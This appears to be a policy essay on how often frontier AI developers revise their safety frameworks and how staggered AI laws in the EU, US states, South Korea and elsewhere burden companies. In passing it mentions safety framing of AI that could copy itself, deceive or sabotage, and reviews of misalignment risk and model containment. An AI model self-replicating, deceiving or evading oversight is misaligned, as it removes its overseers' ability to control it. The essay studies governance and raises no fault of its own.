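Legislators in Colorado and the EU rewrote rules before any company had to follow them. Developers of frontier models write their own safety frameworks, so they should find it easier to learn from using them. They can revise a framework in a few weeks, apply it to the next model and revise it again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

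### Version histories

Anthropic dates every version in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind lists its versions on its website. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a living document and replaced it 16 months later. In the table, replacing a basic commitment also counts as an overhaul.

| Developer and version | Date | Months since the previous version | Kind of change |
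|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | First version |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 13 | Overhaul of the categories; main promise kept |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 5.5 | Maintenance |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 1.5 | Maintenance |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 9.5 | Overhaul |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 1 | Maintenance |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 1 | Maintenance |
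| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 1 | Maintenance |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 1.5 | Maintenance |
| OpenAI, beta version | 18 December 2023 | | First version |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | 16 | Overhaul |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | | First version |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 8.5 | Maintenance, with a section on deceptive AI |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 7.5 | Maintenance, with more kinds of risk |
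| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 7 | Maintenance, with stricter security |

Google DeepMind has revised its framework most regularly. Every version uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from Frontier Risk, calls the latest version an improvement but says the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

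OpenAI changed more in the second version of its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now address AI-driven manipulation through its terms of service instead of the framework. It would also consider releasing models it rated "high risk" if it had reduced the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium".

### One promise through nine versions

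Anthropic's framework covers, among other dangers, models that could automate AI research, which might make AI advance faster than the company could test it. Anthropic has rewritten both the threshold for this danger and its commitment about what it will do once it reaches that threshold.

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2023 | None; a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves | |
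| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which safeguards each one requires |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but explicitly about AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
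| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold should capture acceleration that feeds on itself |

Anthropic's current threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, provided Anthropic also finds it plausible that AI's own research work accounts for much of the doubling. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain, or two normal years of progress in one. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times their cost would also meet the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has been reworded four times in 21 months.

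These rewordings were mostly maintenance, but the February 2026 rewrite changed what happens when a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic split this commitment into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

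Anthropic still promises to delay development in a few situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of everyone else. Otherwise, once it reaches the threshold, it commits to measures such as logging all critical AI development, doing ambitious security research, regularly checking its models' behaviour and having outsiders review its risk reports.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold now concerns a trend as well as single models.

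### How long versions lasted

Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, so its major models came two to six months apart. Its safety framework changed more often during the spring and early summer of 2026, about every five weeks.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy lasted six weeks, during which Anthropic released no new model. Version 3.1 lasted only 27 days, but Anthropic used it in the model card for Mythos Preview, according to the notes in *Autonomy Threat Models*. Version 3.2 had little that applied to models, since it mainly gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The long-lived versions got the most use. Version 2.2 covered three generations of Opus. Version 3.4 had apparently lasted four months by mid-November, when Zinner found nothing newer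 on Anthropic's policy page than the company's August risk report.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It had come to that conclusion the night before. The framework's second version was almost 16 months old, which is old by industry standards, but it still gave OpenAI a definition to test Astra against. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that this and the Hugging Face break-in had made its work on monitoring and containing models more urgent.

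A developer can adapt quickly to changes in its own framework because the people who write it work with the people who apply it, but outsiders take longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published the result on 8 May. By then Anthropic had moved from version 3.0 of its framework to version 3.2. Anthropic now asks its reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving a report, but versions 3.1 and 3.2 each lasted less than 30 days.

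Frequent testing also caused trouble inside Anthropic, which had to repeat its full set of evaluations every three months under version 1.0. Anthropic (2026) reports that its first-year lapses included finishing one round three days late and omitting basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some evaluations. The company found that the schedule made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it extended the interval to six months. This is one of the few direct observations of a pace that was too fast for an AI developer, though it comes from the company that had to do the work.

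### Outside rules on revision

Since 2025, laws and codes have set a minimum frequency for these revisions. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published by the Commission in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. International and American standards bodies revise their texts much more slowly.

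| Text | Minimum rhythm | Duties when the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers review their framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate | Publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Signatories assess their framework every 12 months, or earlier if it may no longer be adequate | Record how and why it changed; give the AI Office access within five business days |
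| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI (December 2023) | ISO, the international standards body, reviews each standard at least every five years | Members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it |
| AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | NIST, the US standards agency, planned a formal review by 2028 | Separate numbers for major and minor versions |

SB 53 and the code require developers to review their frameworks yearly but don't limit how often they may change them. A developer may change its framework every month as long as it explains the changes, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to do so. Anthropic could therefore have replaced versions 3.1 and 3.2 before any justification for them was due, but it has promised to publish each version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The yearly review doesn't have to result in changes, so OpenAI's 16-month gap between versions would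 have been legal if it had reviewed the old version in the meantime.

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about whether a developer follows its own framework. This makes it riskier for a company to leave a promise in its published framework that it no longer intends to honour, so the law may encourage companies to promise less.

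The duty to justify changes may also not cover companies' most important safety documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its safety practices, including internal ones that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If only the compliance document counts, a company could weaken its main framework without having to justify the change under SB 53. But SB 53 defines a framework by its content, so a court might decide that the voluntary document counts too.

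Companies can rely on the EU code only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, so signatories should expect to switch to another text at least once more. The AI Act also requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no interval for them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules.

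NIST has added to its framework without rewriting it, publishing a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and planning to update a companion playbook about twice a year. This is close to the combination of frequent repairs and rare overhauls that did best in the worked example. Rare overhauls don't protect the framework from politics, though. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

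### Learning from use

Some of the revisions came from experience, including the longer testing interval and version 3.1's correction of a sentence that readers had understood in two ways. Anthropic also corrected its risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers.

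METR's reviews also informed the reports. METR (2026) received a second version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report while reviewing the first. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and recommended measures that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic was reporting on leading indicators, though METR may not have been the only reason.

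If a company puts the evidence in regular reports, it can correct an estimate without changing the rule, so the rule can stay the same for longer.

### Loosening promises when they begin to bind

The timing also supports a less generous reading. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and in 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped its promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance. On 14 May it narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Eight days later it released Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that day that the ASL-4 definition was missing. Anthropic replied that its policy did contain ASL-4 thresholds, but these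 lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

Anthropic defended both changes by arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not theft of the model. Both arguments are plausible, but Anthropic could have made them a year earlier, when no release depended on them.

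Version 3.0 is a more mixed case. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold and the pause commitment. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the push for it had lasted about a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have prompted it. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, and that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

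Anthropic's stated reason for revising its central promise, the pause, was a forecast and had little to do with experience. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and its rivals don't, "has not yet arisen". Legislators in Colorado and Brussels also relied on forecasts when they made revisions.

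The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a comparable one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, described the new structure as more sensible but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

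In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on its promises and that breaking them makes later agreements between developers and governments harder. The change could also affect the law, since frameworks like this one served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

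The July 2026 rewording of the research threshold is the hardest to classify. It took effect a week before 15 July, the date that Anthropic's August report covers. Zinner writes that Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, but that by METR's calculation the unpublished figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. When a company is this close to a threshold, the wording can determine whether it has crossed it, so this was a bad time to change the wording. But Anthropic is unlikely to have been trying to avoid the threshold, because in November it declared, based on a forecast, that it had met it.

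METR doesn't think the frameworks' safeguards have been the main protection so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low in July, mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

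Anthropic was less open about research acceleration than about its policy, every version of which readers can compare line by line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can't check whether the research behind the threshold was speeding up as Anthropic described.

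## One AI system under several legal calendars

Anthropic and OpenAI decide when to revise their own safety frameworks, but not when the EU, South Korea or California changes the law. Similarly, a regulator can space its own changes two years apart, but a company that sells the same product everywhere may still face a new duty every few months.

### Two products, 2026 to 2028

The table covers two products. One is software that interviews job applicants by chat and ranks them. The other is a frontier model that produces text and images, made by a developer large enough to fall under California's SB 53. The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the Colorado date comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Californian, New York and South Korean dates come from the rules themselves.

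| Date | Hiring software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California: risk assessments for new uses | California: published safety framework (SB 53), description of training data |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea: notice, risk management and human oversight | South Korea: labels on AI-generated content; safety duties for the largest models |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: telling applicants that they are talking to an AI | EU and California: marking AI-generated content |
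| 2 December 2026 | | EU: marking for older systems; ban on sexual images made without consent |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado and California: notices, access to data, ways to contest or avoid an automated decision | New York: safety framework and fast incident reports |
| 2 August 2027 | | EU: duties for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: high-risk rules | |
| 31 December 2027 | California: risk assessments for older uses | |
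| 1 April 2028 | California: first filing about those assessments | |

Each product gets new duties in five of the 36 months. For the hiring software, two of those months bring EU duties and four bring California duties, with some overlap. The average gap between months with new duties is just under seven months for the hiring software and just under five for the frontier model.

If a vendor needs a year of work before each of its five deadline months, it will be working on two projects at once for 21 of the 32 months between August 2025 and April 2028. With the EU's dates alone, its two projects wouldn't overlap. The 21-month figure overstates the strain, because the projects differ a lot in size. Telling applicants they are talking to an AI takes a sentence on the screen, and the April 2028 filing is mostly a form. Some duties also fall on the employers that use the software, although they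 will ask the vendor for the information they need.

Fines can start later than the law they enforce. South Korea promised not to fine anyone for at least a year after its AI Basic Act took effect, so the first fines could come in January 2027, the same month that new duties begin in Colorado, California and New York. American states often start laws on 1 January. The shared date helps a company when the laws are similar, because it can run one project for Colorado and California, but it creates a rush when they differ.

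Colorado's start date of 1 January 2027 is not certain. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the state's earlier law on 27 April 2026, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warns that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay the replacement. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the same day the duty begins, to write the rules on what companies must tell rejected applicants. Until 2030, however, companies get 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before the attorney general can sue.

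China and Japan are missing from the table because their main rules for these products started earlier. Japan's 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate with the government and contains no fines. China has required providers to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and public chatbots need a security review before launch. Chinese regulators give little notice, publishing the 2023 rules on generative AI about a month before they took effect and the labelling rules less than six months before. A developer in China should therefore expect more in 2028 than a calendar of known dates shows. American developers mostly don't offer their models there, so this matters mainly to Chinese companies.

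### The same product under different definitions

Companies could combine projects more easily if the laws covered the same things.

| Place | Which hiring software the rules cover |
|---|---|
| EU | AI systems meant for recruitment, except some that do only minor tasks and don't profile people |
| Colorado | Any computation on personal data that materially influences the decision |
| California | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision |
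| South Korea | AI used for hiring decisions that significantly affect people's rights |
| New York City (since 2023) | Tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement |

Colorado's test is the easiest to meet. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that a tool materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Loring and Ramsden (2026), in *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out*, note that the draft of this law covered scoring and ranking tools that many companies had assumed the old law did not cover.

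A program might score job applicants with a formula people wrote, for a recruiter who reads every application and can overrule the score. Colorado's law probably covers it. California's rules probably don't, because the recruiter still decides. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't either, because a fixed formula written by people isn't AI under its definition. If the vendor replaces the formula with a trained model, the program comes under the AI Act as well. A compliance team therefore needs to check a tool against each law separately, and check again when the tool changes.

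Definitions of frontier models are more alike. California, South Korea, a failed Utah bill and the main bill in the US House of Representatives all use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that, and some of its duties apply to much smaller models. Deadlines for reporting incidents still differ. California usually allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer that builds a single reporting process will design it for 72 hours.

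### The strictest rule and the latest date

A company may follow one demanding rule everywhere because separate versions would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the strictest rule is European. The approach works best for things a company does once for the whole product, such as testing a model or documenting its training data. It works less well for a notice on a web page, which is easy to show in Colorado and hide in Texas.

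The same habit spreads delays. A vendor that had planned to test its hiring software to the EU's standard by August 2026, and to sell the tested version worldwide, can now wait sixteen months. Applicants in Texas and Japan then also wait for the tested version, although legislators there postponed nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how many vendors had such plans, so the size of this effect is a guess.

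The rules on marking AI-generated content show how easily aligned deadlines can diverge. In October 2025 California postponed its marking rules to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's were due to apply. Nine months later the EU gave systems already on sale until December to comply. California's deadline for those systems was then four months earlier, and a developer that wanted to offer one system worldwide had to meet it.

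Loring and Ramsden, who advise companies at the law firm Jones Walker, recommend building to voluntary standards instead of individual laws. They name the American NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, because neither expires when a legislature repeals a law. This is sensible for work such as listing AI systems and assigning responsibility for them. But only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for AI by October 2026, on quality management. The Commission hadn't yet asked for any on general-purpose models.

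### Where companies launch first

Companies can also respond to staggered rules by launching first wherever duties are lightest or start last. Google's chatbot Bard opened in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but reached the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after their American launch and blamed the EU's competition rules for the delay. Both cases involve laws other than the AI Act, and a company that blames a regulator may have other reasons for a delay, but they show that large firms are willing to launch at different times in different places.

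A vendor gains by launching hiring software in Europe before 2 December 2027, because the exemption for older systems in the AI Act's high-risk rules then covers it. Colorado's law instead applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, regardless of when the vendor sold the software. The same duties apply to a tool launched in December 2026 and one launched in February 2027, so a vendor gains nothing by launching early.

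Attaching a duty to each use is a simple way to remove the incentive, at least for software. It works less well for a machine that a factory bought ten years ago and can't alter. But vendors update hiring tools over the internet, so it is hard to see why the date of sale should matter for them.

### Why each government waits

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain passes an AI law, and has set no timetable for a bill. Canada's AI bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Loring and Ramsden think governments concluded that acting alone was expensive after watching the EU struggle while American companies kept growing without similar duties.

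Waiting can be rational for each government even when it leaves all of them worse off. Suppose a rule would bring each of two countries a benefit of 10. Going first reduces that benefit by 4, because the first country makes mistakes the second can avoid, and each year of delay reduces it by 2. A country that goes first gets 6 and one that copies it a year later gets 8, so both would rather go second. If neither moves for two years, each has lost 4, as much as it would have lost by going first at the start, and one of them still has to go first.

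The investment models don't account for how much of the useful information about AI rules comes from seeing another country's rules in use. If every country waits, that information is never produced.

It is harder to show that one postponement caused another. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the EU's May 2026 deal to delay the AI Act as one sign of the concerns that led Colorado to set up the committee behind its new law. But the committee published its draft in March, so the deal can't have prompted it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal may have had some influence, but the federal government's threats to sue states put more direct pressure on Colorado.

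### Bank capital rules

Governments have tried to solve this problem for banks. Capital rules set how much of a bank's lending its shareholders must fund, so that shareholders take losses before depositors do. A country with stricter rules makes its banks safer but puts them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Central banks and regulators therefore negotiate common rules in the Basel Committee.

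After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee agreed the Basel III package, and finished the last part in December 2017. Large banks may calculate some of their risks with their own models, and the new rules limited how far these could reduce their capital requirements, to no less than 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. Members were supposed to apply the rules from January 2022, but the committee delayed this to January 2023 because of COVID-19.

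| Place | What happened |
|---|---|
| Canada | Applied most of the rules in 2023; in 2025 stopped raising the 72.5% limit step by step |
| Japan | Applied them to its large international banks from March 2024 |
| EU | Applied most of them in January 2025; moved the part on trading risk to 2026, then to 2027 |
| UK | Planned January 2025, then July 2025, January 2026 and January 2027 |
| United States | Proposed its version in July 2023; had no final rule at the end of 2025 |

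The American proposal would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16%, and the banks fought it hard. While it remained unfinished, it delayed rules that were ready in Britain and the EU. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its rules for the third time, citing uncertainty about American plans. That June the European Commission postponed the trading rules again, citing fair competition with banks elsewhere.

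Coordination still helped. The text stayed largely the same while the dates moved, so a London bank that had prepared for 2025 could use most of that work in 2027. Colorado's companies could not do the same. EU legislators had also expected problems and had given the Commission the power to postpone the trading rules by up to two years without a new law. The Bank of England moved its start date but kept 2030 as the year by which the rules would fully apply, so the delays shortened the transition period.

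British banks will start following the Basel Committee's capital rules nine years after the committee agreed them. In the meantime, there will be less protection against the next crisis than regulators had thought necessary. The countries that went first also had reason to regret it, and Canada paused the 72.5% limit after the American rules had stalled.

Banking changes more slowly than AI, so the same delay would be worse for AI rules. In the worked example of a rule that ages fast, each extra year of lag added 16 to the yearly cost, so five extra years would add 80, ten times the cost of a single change. Banks and regulators also broadly agree on how to measure a loss on a loan, which gave the negotiators of capital rules a specific number to debate. AI rules mostly lack such an agreed measure.

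### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, the dispute over who should regulate AI is partly about pace. Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, would replace many legal calendars with one. If Congress bans state rules without writing its own, it imposes a quiet period on all fifty states.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked for a minimally burdensome national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting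 laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC disputes that the president or the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

Federal pressure can slow state legislation even without a federal statute. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that the state's frontier-model bill was "unfixable", and the bill died after passing a House committee with no votes against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

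Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become narrower. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports.

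On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn this limit into a minimum standard. States could keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones, and federal law would override only weaker rules. The full text isn't out, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. At the start of December 2026, no federal law overrides state AI laws in general, so every state date in the calendar stands.

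| Kind of override | Effect on a company's calendar |
|---|---|
| Freeze on state laws | No new state dates for a few years, then possibly many |
| Federal rule as a ceiling | One federal date replaces the state ones |
| Federal rule as a floor | One federal date, plus any stricter state ones |

If Congress sets the standard too low, a federal floor protects people best because states can still set stricter rules. But it does the least for pacing, since developers get a federal compliance date on top of the state ones. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. States would then have less to add, so developers would face fewer separate dates, but the bill would be harder to pass.

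A freeze on state AI laws could leave rules out of date, as any quiet period can in a fast-moving field. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia said on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). When accountants got their four quiet years, the board that promised them could still step in, and did during the financial crisis. States under a freeze couldn't, so they would depend on Congress, which hasn't passed a general AI law so far. A freeze that ended in 2030 could also release several years of postponed state laws at once.

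The threat of an override gives companies another reason to put off preparing for state laws such as Colorado's.

### What unsynchronised rules cost

The best-known number in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is a poor measure of compliance costs. It also depends on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

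The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Any one company faces fewer than 131, because many of the laws deal with matters such as election deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. The calendar for the hiring software has only four months with new duties from American states.

In a survey published in 2018 by the International Federation of Accountants and Business at OECD, an employers' group, more than 250 compliance and regulatory officers at financial institutions estimated that differences between countries' rules cost 5% to 10% of yearly revenue. For a bank with revenue of $10 billion, that would be $500 million to $1 billion a year, which is hard to believe. Both sponsors wanted governments to align their rules, and the respondents were estimating from memory a cost that hardly any firm records separately.

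Neither source separates the problem of differing dates from the problem of differing requirements, though the two call for different remedies. If the requirements are the problem, common dates would help little, because a company would still have to do incompatible projects, all in the same month. At the December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group, gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages and others that restrict the personal data they would need to do it. Spacing the two laws three years apart wouldn't resolve that conflict.

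### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI should benefit the public.

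The compact has no application dates yet, only dates for the negotiations. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham wants leaders to sign at their summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates that summit to 27 and 28 November 2027, four days before the EU's high-risk rules apply and after every dated duty for frontier models in the calendar. Developers can adapt to the compact easily if it only repeats what those laws already require, but any additional requirements would start another round of changes.

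Burnham seems aware of the problem. He conceded that the world couldn't wait for the summit to act, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The government's plan still puts international principles ahead of a British AI law, so until it has one, Britain will depend mostly on developers' cooperation and existing laws.

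The United States may again decide the pace. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The bank rules at least began with an agreement that American regulators helped write, but seven years still passed before most of them applied in the EU. At that speed, a compact signed in Manchester would apply in the EU around the beginning of 2035.

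The principles on transparency and incident reports are already law in California, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Governments could agree on common definitions and a common reporting form without waiting for a treaty, and each could adopt them when it next revises its own law. The dates would still be staggered, but a developer could do the work once.

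## Proposals for ordering and spacing AI rules

Common definitions would reduce the work each rule change creates, but governments would still have to decide the timing and order of the changes. They already have several tools for timing. Proposals on order are newer, and governments have tried few of them.

### Tools for spacing changes

| Tool | How it works | Do companies know the dates early? | Does it limit how much arrives at once? | Does it keep the rule current? |
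|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common start dates | New rules all start on one or two days a year | Yes | No | No |
| Public pipeline | Regulators publish their plans in one list | Roughly | No | No |
| Fixed application date | The law names the day | Yes | No | No |
| Readiness trigger | Duties start once standards or assessors are ready | No | Only by holding back unready rules | No |
| Phasing by company size | Large companies start first | Yes | Yes, for regulators and assessors | No |
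| Sunset or review clause | The law expires, or officials must review it, on a set date | Yes | No | Only if the review is a real one |
| Adjustable threshold | An agency can change a number in the rule | Partly | No | Yes, if the number is the part that ages |

Common start dates work best when one piece of work can satisfy several rules. The US Food and Drug Administration sets a single compliance date for the food-labelling rules it issues over two years, so that companies can redesign their packaging once. Rules from 2025 and 2026 share the date of 1 January 2028, which gives companies between one and three years' notice. British governments have aimed since the mid-2000s to start new business rules on 6 April or 1 October. An AI developer can similarly revise a model's documentation once for four rules. But four new safety tests take much longer than one, so a common date for them would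 only bunch the work together, as happened with the accounting standards that came due in January 2009.

Britain's financial regulators publish a list of their planned initiatives twice a year. The tenth edition, the Financial Services Regulatory Initiatives Forum's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), covers the plans of nine public bodies, including the Bank of England and the Treasury, for the next 24 months. It gives a timetable and a rating of the likely impact on firms for each of 135 initiatives, and marks those whose timing has changed since the last edition. A bank can use it to see if three demanding projects fall in the same quarter, but nobody is responsible for moving one of them. The list also leaves out most initiatives by international bodies and anything a supervisor asks of a single firm.

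UK Finance (2020), the banks' trade body, noticed this problem in the first edition. It warned that important milestones clustered around the turn of the year, just as the Brexit transition ended, and urged the regulators to sequence them. It added that so many dates were still "to be announced" that nobody could fully judge the sequence. Five years later, a House of Lords committee found that the combined compliance burden on financial firms was disproportionately high and poorly understood, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The number of initiatives hasn't fallen steadily. An earlier edition listed 124, 13% fewer than the one before, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's notice *Regulators Forum publishes Regulatory Initiatives Grid to support innovation and stability*.

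An AI version would be cheap and would save every company from compiling its own calendar. Spacing the changes as well as announcing them would require someone with the authority to postpone one, as the NRC could when it agreed on a joint schedule with the Duane Arnold nuclear plant.

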